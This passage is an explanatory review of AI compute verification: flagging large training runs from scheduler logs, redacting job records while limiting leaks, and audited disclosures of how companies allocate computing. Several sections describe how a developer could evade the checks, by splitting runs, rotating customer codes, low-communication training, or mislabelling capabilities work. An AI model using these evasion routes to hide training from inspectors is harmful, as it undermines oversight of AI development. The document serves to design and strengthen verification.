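5. If none does, label it "non-training".

The paper suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for the first quantity, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in the executive order, to allow for runs that someone has split up. The rate threshold should be so low that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per second, the peak speed of 1,000 accelerators like Lindqvist's. The bandwidth threshold should correspond to the speed of the best connections between GPUs.

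Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed training runs, and the label "potentially training" is meant to prompt an inspection rather than an accusation. They also argue that a customer can disguise a workload only by adding to it. For example, a customer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot, but must still run the operations that training requires.

### Adding up one customer's workloads

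The second algorithm takes the workloads that the first one flagged and looks for sets that could belong together. It repeats the search for every time window between the customer's earliest start and latest end:

1. Find workloads that ran one after another and add up their operations. If the total reaches the legal limit, or the combined rate reaches the rate threshold, mark the customer for inspection.
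2. Find workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. Add them up and apply the same tests.
3. Combine the successive workloads with the communicating ones and test again.

Suppose Pellworth Robotics runs twelve jobs in succession, each on 16,384 accelerators for 16 days. If each accelerator has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation, each job uses about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The first eleven jobs use 9.97 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total passes 10²⁶ on the first day of the twelfth. All twelve take 192 days and use 1.09 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

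The algorithm would trigger an inspection much sooner, because it counts the operations the accelerators could perform at 100% utilisation. That total passes 10²⁶ during the fifth job, around day 71. The rate test would trigger one even sooner, at the first job, because Pellworth's accelerators have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, sixteen times the threshold.

The rate test makes it almost unnecessary to add up successive jobs, because a customer who stayed below the rate threshold would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, however many jobs the work was split into. But the test also produces many false alarms. Taken literally, it would flag a ten-minute trial on 1,100 accelerators, as well as every chatbot running on that many. Seferis and Fist think this is acceptable because only a few companies work at this scale. At a busy site, an inspector would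 probably want to ignore short jobs or use a higher rate threshold, which would make the running total important again.

The total has to cover all stages of a model's training. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,200 GPU-hours for one released model, of which the largest stage took 25,147, less than half. The list leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs, which would all appear in a scheduler log. An inspector's total will therefore usually be higher than the developer's own figure, even when both are reported honestly.

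Searching every possible set of jobs is impractical, since a customer with just 40 jobs has about a trillion sets. To search for jobs that ran one after another, the inspector can instead use weighted interval scheduling, a standard method that quickly finds the non-overlapping jobs with the largest total, even among millions of records.

Adding up jobs also requires the inspector to know which ones belong to the same customer, so a redacted log must give each customer the same pseudonym across all jobs and sites. The algorithm relies on the provider's identity checks to link accounts held by the same customer.

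The paper reports no experiment. It supports its three claims that the method works with short arguments from its assumptions, so it gives no measured rate of false alarms or missed runs. Alibaba's trace might allow a partial test, because it labels workloads by type and records how many GPUs they held. A researcher could at least count how often large inference workloads exceed the first two thresholds.

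### What the scheduler log leaves out

Scheduler records provide only part of the information the algorithms need. An inspector can use them to estimate the number of operations and operations per second, but they normally don't record traffic between machines or between jobs.

Without the bandwidth figure, the first algorithm can label a job "training" only if the customer declares it. If a pretraining run and a chatbot each used 16,384 accelerators, it would label both "potentially training". Without the traffic figure, the second algorithm can't determine whether two simultaneous jobs were working together. The inspector could add up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs to be safe, but a large AI company with many unrelated projects would then always exceed the limit.

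Some sites measure this traffic. Konishi and colleagues used counters on each machine's network cards to examine two large jobs on SAKURAONE. In one, all eight ports on the busiest machine peaked at about 22.6 gigabytes per second. In the other, six ports reached about 18.9 gigabytes per second and two stayed near 8.0. The counters on the network switches were less useful because they mixed the traffic of different jobs. An agreement that used Seferis and Fist's method would therefore have to require readings from each machine and a record of which job was using it at the time.

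### Training with little communication

Ordinary training needs fast connections because the accelerators have to combine their results after nearly every batch of data. The algorithms rely on this for both the bandwidth threshold and the test for simultaneous workloads. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if separate groups of accelerators could train one model while exchanging almost no data.

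They consider this unlikely at the frontier. Their 2026 paper discusses experiments from 2023 and 2024 that trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight GPUs each, and reduced communication about 500-fold. They argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and regular exchange of data in a frontier run.

Later estimates are less reassuring. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites Google research in which groups combined their results about 2,000 times less often with little loss of performance, and estimates that compression could also make each exchange 100 times smaller. It is unclear whether these savings hold for the very largest models, since most of the evidence comes from smaller ones.

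A training run split into groups that rarely combine their results could stay below the traffic threshold. Seferis and Fist would set that threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates during training, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. Communicating in full at each of 100,000 updates would move 200,000 terabytes, and a threshold a thousand times lower would be 200 terabytes. Groups that combined their results 2,000 times less often would exchange only 100 terabytes. A threshold of 10 terabytes would catch them, but copying the finished model to five other sites would also reach it.

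Their argument about disguise is also weaker here than it looks, because fake activity can only add to a workload's traffic, while a different training method can reduce it. The number of operations is much harder to reduce this way, so inspectors have good reason to rely on total accelerator-hours and treat communication as supporting evidence. If a company runs jobs at several sites, they would need to add up the hours across all of them, whether or not the jobs seem to communicate. That total sets an upper bound on the company's training compute, so a total below the limit shows that the company stayed within it, but a higher total doesn't prove a violation.

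### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which can account for a large part of the computing and can run on different machines from those that adjust the parameters.

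In a scheduler log, such a run might appear as one modest training job and a much larger group of jobs that look like a chatbot service. An inspector who counts only the training job will get an estimate that is far too low, but counting everything that resembles inference may include work for the company's real customers. The first algorithm would probably still flag the larger group for its size. The second might link that group to the training job through the data they exchange, but it would need traffic readings to do so.

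The share of training done by reinforcement learning varies a great deal between models. The Indic model's final reinforcement learning run took 763 of the 53,200 GPU-hours, so misclassifying its jobs would hardly change the total. For a model that received most of its training this way, the same mistake could hide most of the run. An agreement could avoid some of the confusion by counting inference toward the limit when it is done to train a model, and by extending the run label to those jobs.

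### Whether totals are worth checking

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) that knowing total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch secret AI development or use. Rival states might agree on rules that don't depend on how many accelerators a job held. In Cankaya's examples, developers would have to register their models during and after training, run only models on an approved list, prevent certain uses such as fraud, and keep their models' written reasoning readable to humans.

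Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. If two jobs ran the same model on the same machines for the same number of hours, their scheduler records would be identical even if one answered medical questions and the other wrote scam messages. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (each time a model processes an input). Devices on the network cables would capture this evidence, and inspectors would check random samples of it in a secure environment.

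One commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper, *A System Overview for Near Term Low Trust AI Compute*, thought such detailed evidence was a reasonable goal for later but too much for now. The commenter, who disclosed having applied to work on a related project, cited Seferis and Fist and argued for cheap, coarse warnings from data that cloud providers already collect, because a finding of "potentially training" only has to trigger an inspection. The United Nations brief is also fairly optimistic, and lists the amount of compute and its allocation to training or inference among the things that inspectors could verify today or soon. Scheduler records are much better suited to verifying the amount of compute than its allocation.

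The reply is convincing for a cap on large training runs, because the inspector doesn't need to know which model a customer trained if the customer never had enough accelerator-hours to exceed the cap. For example, 2,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second can perform at most 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, so no customer could reach 10²⁶ in that time at a site of that size alone. At a larger site, the job records would narrow the search to a handful of customers, who would then have to provide more evidence. The cap would need regular revision, since the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate cited by Seferis and Fist.

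The coarse approach becomes less useful if it flags too much. Another commenter, discussing a different detector in Cankaya's design, warned that inspectors would learn to dismiss its alarms after repeated false ones. The same could easily happen with a threshold that every popular chatbot exceeds. Cankaya's objection also still applies to any rule about which models run and what they do, so an agreement with such rules would need other evidence from the start.

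The table below covers rules an agreement might contain, including Cankaya's examples. It assumes the records are complete and true, and that the inspector knows the chip types and can group jobs by customer.

| Rule | Can size, duration and allocation test it? | What else the inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| No job may hold more than a set number of accelerators | Yes, directly | Evidence on whether separate jobs worked together |
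| A site must stop all AI work for a period | Yes, if the site's accelerators have no allocations in that period | Independent evidence that they were idle |
| No training run may exceed a set number of FLOP | Partly. Low totals can rule out a violation, but high totals only raise a question | Utilisation, traffic between machines, and the purpose of the largest jobs |
| Developers must declare large training runs in advance | Partly. A large allocation without a declaration stands out, but it could be inference | Evidence that separates training from inference |
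| Only a set share of a site's computing may go to training | Poorly, because the split depends on the host's labels | A check of the labels, including inference done for reinforcement learning |
| Developers must register every model and saved checkpoint | No. The records can only suggest when a large model was in training | Commitments to the model files |
| Only approved models may run | No | Evidence of which model produced the outputs |
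| Approved models must not serve banned uses | No | Samples of inputs and outputs, checked under confidentiality |
| Models must keep their reasoning readable | No | Tests of the models themselves |

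## Redacting job records and measuring what still leaks

For each field of a job record, the host can delete the entry, replace it, make it less precise or leave it unchanged. The table below shows Lindqvist's invented record, with a few fields added, next to the version a very cautious host might hand over.

| Field | Original record | Cautious redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Job number | 730218 | Deleted |
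| User | m.lindqvist | Deleted |
| Customer | Pellworth Robotics | P-5093, a new code for this job only |
| Job name | base-model-3-pretrain | Deleted |
| Command line | train.py --config /home/m.lindqvist/bm3/large.yaml | Deleted |
| Accelerators | 16,384 | 16,384 to 32,767 |
| Machines | 2,048 names, starting with hall2-node0001 | Deleted |
| Submitted | 1 March, 17:40 | Deleted |
| Start | 3 March, 08:00 | Day 212 |
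| End | 26 April, 08:00 | 32 to 63 days after the start |
| Outcome | Completed | Deleted |

An inspector could do very little with the redacted version. Some of the changes protect real secrets, but others make the inspector's job much harder while protecting almost nothing.

### Deleting fields

Deletion works best for text that users type freely, because names appear in it unpredictably. In *Pseudonymization at Scale*, Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues (2022) describe preparing two years of user activity data from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for release. They replaced every user name with a code, but user names also appeared inside file and directory names, and some programs had cut them to eight characters. In their hypothetical example, Joseph Smith has the user name "joesmith" and keeps his work in a directory called "joe". Replacing "joesmith" would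 leave the directory name unchanged, while replacing "joe" everywhere would also change the name of a text editor.

A host that deletes the job name and command line avoids this problem. The inspector loses some hints about the job's purpose, but these were never reliable.

How useful a log remains after redaction depends on the question the reader wants to answer. In *Anonymization of System Logs for Privacy and Storage Benefits*, Ghiasvand and Ciorba (2017) took 13 months of operating-system messages from Taurus, a cluster in Dresden, and replaced each sensitive word with a general symbol. For example, "Accepted publickey for Siavash from 4.3.2.1" became a statement that some user had logged in with some key from some address. They then shortened each resulting pattern to an eight-character code. About 35% of the words were sensitive, and almost every message lost the detail that set it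 apart from others of its type. Yet when they repeated an earlier study of how failures on Taurus were related, the results were identical, because that study used only the type, place and time of each event, not who caused it. An inspector who wants to add up a customer's jobs also needs to know which jobs share an owner.

Giving each machine a code is better than deleting the machine list. Without the list, the inspector can't check whether two jobs claimed the same accelerators at the same time, or whether a job ran on machines marked as broken in the maintenance records. Codes would allow both checks and still hide the layout of the building.

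### Replacing names with codes

Many operators make pseudonyms with a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. A good hash function is impractical to reverse, but anyone can try to recover a user name by hashing likely names and looking for a match in the log. Suppose an attacker knows that the host's user names consist of an initial, a dot and a surname, as in "m.lindqvist". With 26 initials and 100,000 common surnames, there are 2.6 million possible names, which a laptop computing a million hashes per second could try in under three seconds. Customer names are even easier to recover, because few companies rent 16,384 accelerators and the attacker has fewer names to try.

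Shortening a hash doesn't stop someone from guessing the name behind it. NLR, an American energy laboratory, released Slurm records from its Kestrel supercomputer in which seven-character hashes replace the user, account, job name and four other fields. If the characters are hexadecimal, there are about 268 million possible hashes, so a guessed name that produces a matching hash is probably correct, unless the hash also depends on a secret.

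With a keyed hash, the host mixes a long, secret random number, the key, into every calculation, so an attacker without the key can't test guesses. Google used this method for a trace of about 11,000 machines that it released in November 2011. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein (2012), in *Obfuscatory obscanturism*, explain that Google used a different key for each type of text field, so a reader could not tell whether a user and a job had the same name. Within a field, equal names still gave equal codes. Google also standardised job names before hashing them, so that a job kept the same code each time it ran.

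Readers sometimes need to match fields across tables. In traces of a scientific cloud that Argonne National Laboratory hosts, the publishers used the same key for machine names in two tables so readers could join them. Inspectors would need machine names to share a key across the job records, the machine inventory and the maintenance records.

Some codes are designed to preserve more than whether two values are the same. In *F-DATA*, Antici, Bartolini and colleagues (2025) released job records from the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku after using a language model to convert sensitive text into numbers that help predict how jobs behave. They describe the conversion as irreversible, but an attacker who can run the same language model could convert likely job names and look for a match, as with an unkeyed hash. A host with commercial secrets should therefore avoid this method.

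Errors in redaction software can also deprive the reader of information. Google's 2019 trace was supposed to include a code for each user, but a bug left the field empty, according to Google's *Update on the cluster trace v3*. Before the 2011 trace was released, Reiss and colleagues compared the redacted data with another internal source and found errors in both their redaction software and their monitoring.

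### One code per customer or one per job

A host can use the same keyed code for all of a customer's jobs or create a new one for each job. Ghiasvand and Ciorba (2018), in *Assessing Data Usefulness for Failure Analysis in Anonymized System Logs*, propose a way to measure how such choices affect a log's usefulness. For each type of message, they divide the number of distinct codes after redaction by the number of distinct values before it, then average the results, weighted by how common each type is. In a sample of 20 messages, replacing all user names with one symbol preserved 61% of the usefulness, using separate symbols for ordinary and privileged users preserved 78%, and giving each user a separate code preserved 100%. The percentages apply only to this small sample and to failure analysis, but they show that most of a name's value to an analyst comes from telling users apart.

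The measure does not capture the opposite mistake, giving one customer too many codes. Suppose again that Lindqvist's run consists of nine six-day jobs. If the jobs share one code for Pellworth Robotics, the inspector can add them up and find that they exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but if each has its own code, they appear to be unrelated jobs, each well under the limit. An inspector might suspect a connection because the jobs are the same size and follow one another, but a dishonest customer could easily vary their size and timing.

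Changing the codes even once a year can stop inspectors from linking a customer's jobs before and after the change. *SDSC Paragon*, a page in a public collection of supercomputer logs called the Parallel Workloads Archive, describes logs from a machine in San Diego. The 1995 and 1996 logs were redacted separately, so nobody can tell whether user 23 in one is user 23 in the other, and the archive warns against joining them. If a host changed all its codes on 1 April, Pellworth's 54-day run would appear as two customers' jobs of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, both below a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

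Changing the codes can hide only a limited amount of training if each code lasts at least as long as the longest plausible training run, which Seferis and Fist put at about 18 months. A run can then cross at most one change of codes. A customer who stays under the limit before and after the change could train with at most twice the permitted compute, so an inspector who asks about any total above half the limit would still notice. If the customer is honest, the inspector could join the two parts of a run using a run label that stays the same through the change.

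EGI, a European federation of research computing centers, collects individual job records from many countries. Under EGI's *SPG:Drafts:Accounting Policy*, sites encrypt user names before sending the records. The encrypted name is different in every record, even for the same user, so someone who intercepts the records cannot group them by user. Managers appointed by each research community can decode its users' names, and some of EGI's operations and security staff can also see records by user. Under an AI agreement, a joint secretariat could similarly hold the key and replace each one-time encrypted name with a stable code before inspectors see the log. It could also give each customer one code across all hosts.

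The format described in EGI's *Grid Accounting* requires the site, job number, start and end times, duration, processor time and a rating of the machine's speed. The user name is optional, and EGI's server stores "None" if a site leaves it out. The number of processors is also optional, but it would have to be mandatory for an AI inspection.

EGI has done less well at deleting names. The draft policy says that the central database must delete or anonymise names within a year. In slides from August 2012, EGI reported that a review had found that this rule had never been applied and that the database was keeping names indefinitely. Alison Packer, of Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council, later told users that the policy would take effect in the central database on 1 July 2013. EGI's current privacy notice allows up to 18 months. If an AI agreement promises hosts that inspectors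 will delete the hosts' logs, it should therefore include a way to check that the inspectors have done so.

### Rounding sizes and durations

The cautious host rounded both the accelerators and the days down to powers of two. Since 16,384 is already a power of two, the inspector sees a range of 16,384 to 32,767 accelerators, and 54 days becomes 32 to 63. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, the smallest possible job is:

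16,384 × 32 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The largest has twice the accelerators and twice the days, so it reaches 7.2 × 10²⁵. If the limit is 5 × 10²⁵, the inspector can't tell whether the job complied. In general, if the top of each range is r times the bottom, two rounded fields leave the compute uncertain by a factor of r². Other ways of rounding do much less damage:

| Rounding | What the inspector sees | Compute at 40% utilisation (10²⁵ FLOP) | Can the inspector test a limit of 5 × 10²⁵? |
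|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,384 accelerators, 54 days | 3.1 | Yes |
| Both down to two significant figures | 16,000 to 16,999 accelerators, 54 days and some hours | 3.0 to 3.2 | Yes |
| Both down to one significant figure | 10,000 to 19,999 accelerators, 50 to 59 days | 1.7 to 4.1 | Yes |
| Both down to powers of two | 16,384 to 32,767 accelerators, 32 to 63 days | 1.8 to 7.2 | No |
| Only accelerator-hours, down to a power of two | 16.8 to 33.6 million accelerator-hours | 2.4 to 4.8 | Yes, narrowly |

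Rounding to two significant figures makes the inspector's estimate only slightly less precise, because the uncertainty about utilisation is already much larger than the rounding error. Rounding accelerator-hours once is better than rounding accelerators and days separately, but it hides how many accelerators the job held at a time.

Coarse rounding also hides a model's size less well than it hides the training compute. A competitor can estimate the size from the compute with the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. For 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this suggests about 510 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 230 billion at 100. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the estimated size grows with the square root of the compute. The fourfold range from rounding to powers of two therefore becomes a twofold range in parameters, about 390 to 780 billion at 20 tokens each. Rounding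 this coarsely prevents the inspector from checking the run against the limit but still lets the competitor learn roughly how large the model is.

Rounding fails if other data reveal the exact number. A record that lists codes for 2,048 machines, next to an inventory with eight accelerators per machine, reveals a total of 16,384 accelerators whatever the accelerator field contains. Rounding the same number in two different ways can also reveal more than either rounding alone. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021) describes such an "intersection attack" on two hospitals that separately publish records with patients' ages in broad groups. A patient who visited both may be the only person who fits both sets of records. Similarly, if one release gives a job's size as 16,384 to 32,767 accelerators and another gives it as 10,000 to 19,999, a reader of both knows that it is between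 16,384 and 19,999. A host should therefore use the same rounding method in every release.

Google took another approach in its 2011 trace, dividing all machine capacities by the largest one. Reiss and colleagues expected this to fail for processor use, because many programs use exactly one processor core. The resulting spike in the data remains visible even when readings are grouped in steps of a fifth of a core, and a reader who finds it can work out the true scale. Accelerator counts would be even easier to recover, since the most common job on many clusters uses a single GPU. Adding random noise has a similar weakness, because a reader can average it out over many similar jobs.

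### Shifting dates

The cautious record starts on "Day 212" because the host has shifted every date by the same secret amount. Durations and the order of jobs stay correct, so the inspector can still calculate FLOP. However, the inspector can't compare the log with power readings, network measurements or declarations that carry real dates, and so loses most of the independent evidence.

A determined reader could often work out the shift anyway. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains a year of Slurm records from a French physics computing center, with codes for users and accounts but exact times. Users submitted fewer jobs at night, at weekends and during holidays, and the center closed for maintenance on four announced days. If the dataset had used shifted dates, anyone who remembered those four days could have reversed the shift. *The Standard Workload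 Format*, from the Parallel Workloads Archive, also counts time from the start of each log, but this is for convenience, and the header may give the real starting date.

Rounding times is better than shifting them, but the rounding method matters. Kokolis and colleagues project that hardware faults would stop a job the size of Lindqvist's run every 1.8 hours on average. If those faults occur at random, rounding each attempt's length down to whole hours would erase about a quarter of the run's recorded time. Rounding every start and end time to the nearest hour largely avoids this loss because the errors cancel out, and it never makes successive jobs on one machine appear to overlap.

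### Grouping small jobs

A host can hide most of its customers' daily activity by merging small jobs into weekly totals. The inspector loses little information if the size cut-off for merging is low enough. A job on 255 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could perform at most 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so it could not reach 10²⁵ in that time. The totals have to be separate for each customer, because otherwise someone could split a large run into hundreds of small jobs and hide them in the combined total.

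The cut-off should apply to the number of accelerators. If the host instead grouped every job below 30,000 accelerator-hours, the group would include most of Lindqvist's interrupted attempts, since 16,384 accelerators running for 1.8 hours use only about 29,500 accelerator-hours.

### Matching records to outside information

Someone can identify a customer from a record without names by matching it with other information, which researchers call linkage. Reiss and colleagues give the example of Gmail. Even if Google had replaced the service's name with a code, a reader could identify it in a trace from a burst of failed tasks on the date of a publicised outage.

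Large training runs are especially easy to link to a customer. Suppose Pellworth announces a new model in June and mentions that training took about eight weeks. A competitor with the log would look for a very large job of that length that ended in spring, and there might be only one. Some developers publish exact figures, such as the GPU-hours published for the Indic model's training stages, and a job or series of jobs with a matching total would stand out in any log. Because the log uses a stable code for each customer to help the inspector, a competitor who identifies the customer behind one job also learns which other jobs are that customer's. At a site with 20,000 accelerators, only one job of 16,384 can run at a time. Everyone in the business may already know who the largest customer is, and could attribute the job to it without any attack.

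Heavy or regular use can also reveal who smaller users are. In Cochard and Simon's data, one user code accounts for 27.9% of all jobs, and colleagues could probably guess whose it is. In the San Diego logs, the Parallel Workloads Archive noticed a set of 16 jobs that ran every day at about 3:45 a.m. and concluded that they were probably automatic system maintenance.

Researchers have measured re-identification more thoroughly on other kinds of records. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (2015) tested an attacker who has two datasets about the same people, one with names and one without. The attacker could identify a large fraction of users in phone, web-browsing and GPS data using only each person's histogram, such as how often they visited each place. The results depended mainly on the length of data collection, the number of users and the level of detail. A scheduler log that uses the same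 codes for 18 months would offer plenty of data, but the attacker would still need a second dataset with names, such as stolen invoices.

The structure of the tasks inside a job may reveal what it computes. *The Case for the Anonymization of Offloaded Computation* (2023) trained models to recognise computations from this structure, partly on 20,000 samples of ten batch jobs from Alibaba's cloud. This is a reason to leave the order and connections of tasks out of any records from inner schedulers such as Ray, and to hand over only sizes and times.

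Before an inspection, a host can measure how much its redacted log still reveals about customers. It could count how many customers could plausibly own each large job, given the job's size and dates. It could also give the log to employees who have not seen the original, along with press releases and a list of possible customers, and check how many owners they identify correctly. Reiss and colleagues warn that nobody can prove a trace is completely clean, so a good result would not guarantee safety. The largest customers are likely to be identifiable even after redaction, so to protect them the host has to rely on restricting who may see the log and what they may copy.

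### Differential privacy and synthetic traces

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. The publisher adds random noise so that, for any two logs D and D′ that differ by one job, and any set of possible results S:

P[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[result from D′ is in S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, including a job can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A standard method for publishing a total adds noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one job can change the total.

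Differential privacy suits small jobs much better than large ones. In a week, a job on 255 accelerators can add at most 42,840 accelerator-hours. At ε = 1, the average noise would be the same size, or 1.3% of the weekly capacity of a site with 20,000 accelerators. Hiding Lindqvist's job would take noise of about 2.75 million accelerator-hours, or 82% of that capacity. This conflict is expected because differential privacy is meant to hide whether any particular record exists, while the inspector is trying to find out whether the log contains a certain kind of job.

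The method has other drawbacks for an inspection. Each new release weakens the guarantee, so releasing weekly totals at ε = 1 for a year would weaken it to ε = 52 for a job that ran throughout. The guarantee also covers only one job, while a customer may run thousands. Finally, as Reiss and colleagues note, the method preserves totals by design, and these may be what a company wants to hide.

A synthetic trace contains invented jobs with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. Researchers can use it to test schedulers, and inspectors could practise on it. It can't serve as evidence, because its jobs never happened, and a program that imitates typical activity might well leave out the one unusual job that matters.

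### A recommended redaction schedule

The schedule below assumes that the agreement limits the size of training runs and that the host can later prove that each redacted record matches the original.

| Field | What the host should do | Lindqvist's record afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job number | Replace with a code that the host can trace back | J-88214 | The two sides can discuss one job without revealing how many the site runs |
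| User | Withhold | Blank | Customer codes and run labels already group the jobs, and staff names put people at risk |
| Customer | Replace with a keyed code, the same at all sites for at least 18 months | C-417 | The inspector can add up split runs |
| Run label | Replace with a keyed code that lasts for the whole run | R-2096 | It joins restarted jobs, even when customer codes change |
| Job name, command line, scripts | Withhold, but keep the originals | Blank | Free text leaks names in ways that software misses |
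| Accelerators and chip type | Leave exact | 16,384, with the chip's model name | The FLOP calculation needs both, and the machine codes would reveal the number anyway |
| Machines | Replace with keyed codes that match the inventory and maintenance records | 2,048 codes | The inspector can detect machines that two jobs claimed at once |
| Submit, start and end | Keep the real dates and round to the nearest hour | 1 March, 18:00; 3 March, 08:00; 26 April, 08:00 | The inspector can compare the log with power readings and declarations |
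| Outcome | Reduce to "running" or "ended" | Ended | Cancelled and failed jobs also use computing, and details reveal technical trouble |
| Jobs on fewer than 256 accelerators | Merge into weekly totals for each customer and chip type | Not affected | This hides most daily activity, but split runs still add up |

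## Publishing audited totals instead of individual job records

Even a carefully redacted log reveals the size and dates of a company's largest jobs. A company could instead keep a full database of its computing, let auditors examine it on site, and publish only the share of accelerator-hours that went to each kind of work. Outsiders might learn that 20% went to research on more capable models, but not which jobs made up that 20%.

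*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a system for leading AI companies, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. The paper argues that these companies should slow down by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable, which it calls pacing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs a similar system, because a company could otherwise break the rules on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit, so a company could instead give its totals to inspectors in confidence.

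### The workload database

The company would first log all the computing it uses, with the accelerator-hours, chip type and time of each workload. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Further details in the database |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Inference for customers | Account key, model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
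| Inference for staff | Internal key, model, number of tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, transcript, and the workloads it monitors |

Some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which the company doesn't store what they send or receive, so it would not log their transcripts. An auditor could see which model ran for these customers and how much text it processed, but not what the text was about.

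A scheduler can supply the owner, chip type, times and accelerator-hours, but most other details must come from other software. Suppose 10,000 accelerators run one model that both customers and employees use. Over two weeks, the scheduler log shows a single allocation of 3.36 million accelerator-hours. If the model's request logs show that employees accounted for 30% of the tokens, the company could assign about a million of those hours to internal use. This is only an estimate, because some tokens take more computing than others.

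The database would contain nearly everything a cautious host removes from a scheduler log, and also conversations the scheduler never recorded. In one of Dean and Larsen's invented entries, a named researcher uses 96,000 GPU-hours to run a training script. An auditor could ask that researcher what the job was for.

### Converting different chips to one unit

A company with several types of chip can't simply add up their hours. Dean and Larsen would convert them all to a common unit, such as the hours an H100 would need for the same work, and publish the conversion ratios.

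The choice of ratio can change the result a great deal. Suppose a company uses 100 million hours on H100s to serve customers and 40 million hours on a newer chip for research:

| H100-hours per hour on the newer chip | Research share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no conversion) | 29% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 2.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 55% |

There may be no single correct ratio. A newer chip could be three times as fast as an H100 at training but only twice as fast at generating text, because training depends more on arithmetic and generating text depends more on memory. If the company chose the ratio after seeing its figures, it could pick the most flattering one, so an agreement should fix the ratios before each reporting period. The company should also publish its hours for each chip type within each category, since readers can't repeat the conversion from the ratios alone.

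### Sorting work by purpose

AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into "capabilities" work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training better models, and internal inference that supports any of these. They admit they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside it can't contribute much to capabilities.

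This is much broader than the European Commission's count of training compute, which leaves out exploratory research. Lifland explains why a pacing rule should include such research. If a rule only delayed training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms in the meantime, then make a sudden leap when the next run was allowed. A rival could also steal the unused improvements.

The company would separately estimate its idle computing, which includes spare machines, downtime and unused new racks. Idle time inside a research job's allocation should still count as research. Otherwise the company could reduce its reported research share by reclassifying that time as idle.

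### The example disclosures

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. They illustrate it with an invented company that has not slowed down. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), also shows the company's figures after it has moved computing away from capabilities:

| Category | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
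| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The total includes customer use that feeds into training. The 1% in the second column is the disclosed total of 20% minus the 19% for research and development.

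Each disclosure would also explain the method, give an estimated error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random so that a project that used twice as much computing is twice as likely to be included.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

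Because these figures are shares, they don't show how much computing a company uses for research. Its research computing could double while its research share stayed at 20%, if its total computing also doubled. An outsider could roughly estimate the amount by multiplying the share by an estimate of the company's total computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes such estimates for five large developers, covering the computing each one uses, whether it owns or rents the chips.

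### Why the basic method could fail

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a cap has a strong reason to misreport, since every hour it moves out of the capabilities category gives it more time to catch up with a competitor.

Their diagram marks seven points of attack. Five lie between the chips and the database, where a company could keep work out of the records or record it wrongly. The authors worry most about the other two, which affect the step from the database to the published totals. These are external computing, meaning research run on another company's machines, and putting capabilities work in the wrong category. Neither requires a deliberate lie. If managers reward teams for a low capabilities figure, staff will tend to describe borderline projects as safety work. The authors also worry about lying executives and conspiracies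 hidden from the leadership.

One remedy they recommend is legal liability, which they expect would make boards and chief executives check their company's figures more carefully. The disclosure would start as part of the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and later move to financial filings or a regulation with real penalties. The company would also have to state explicitly that it was not using external computing to get around the rules or misclassifying capabilities work.

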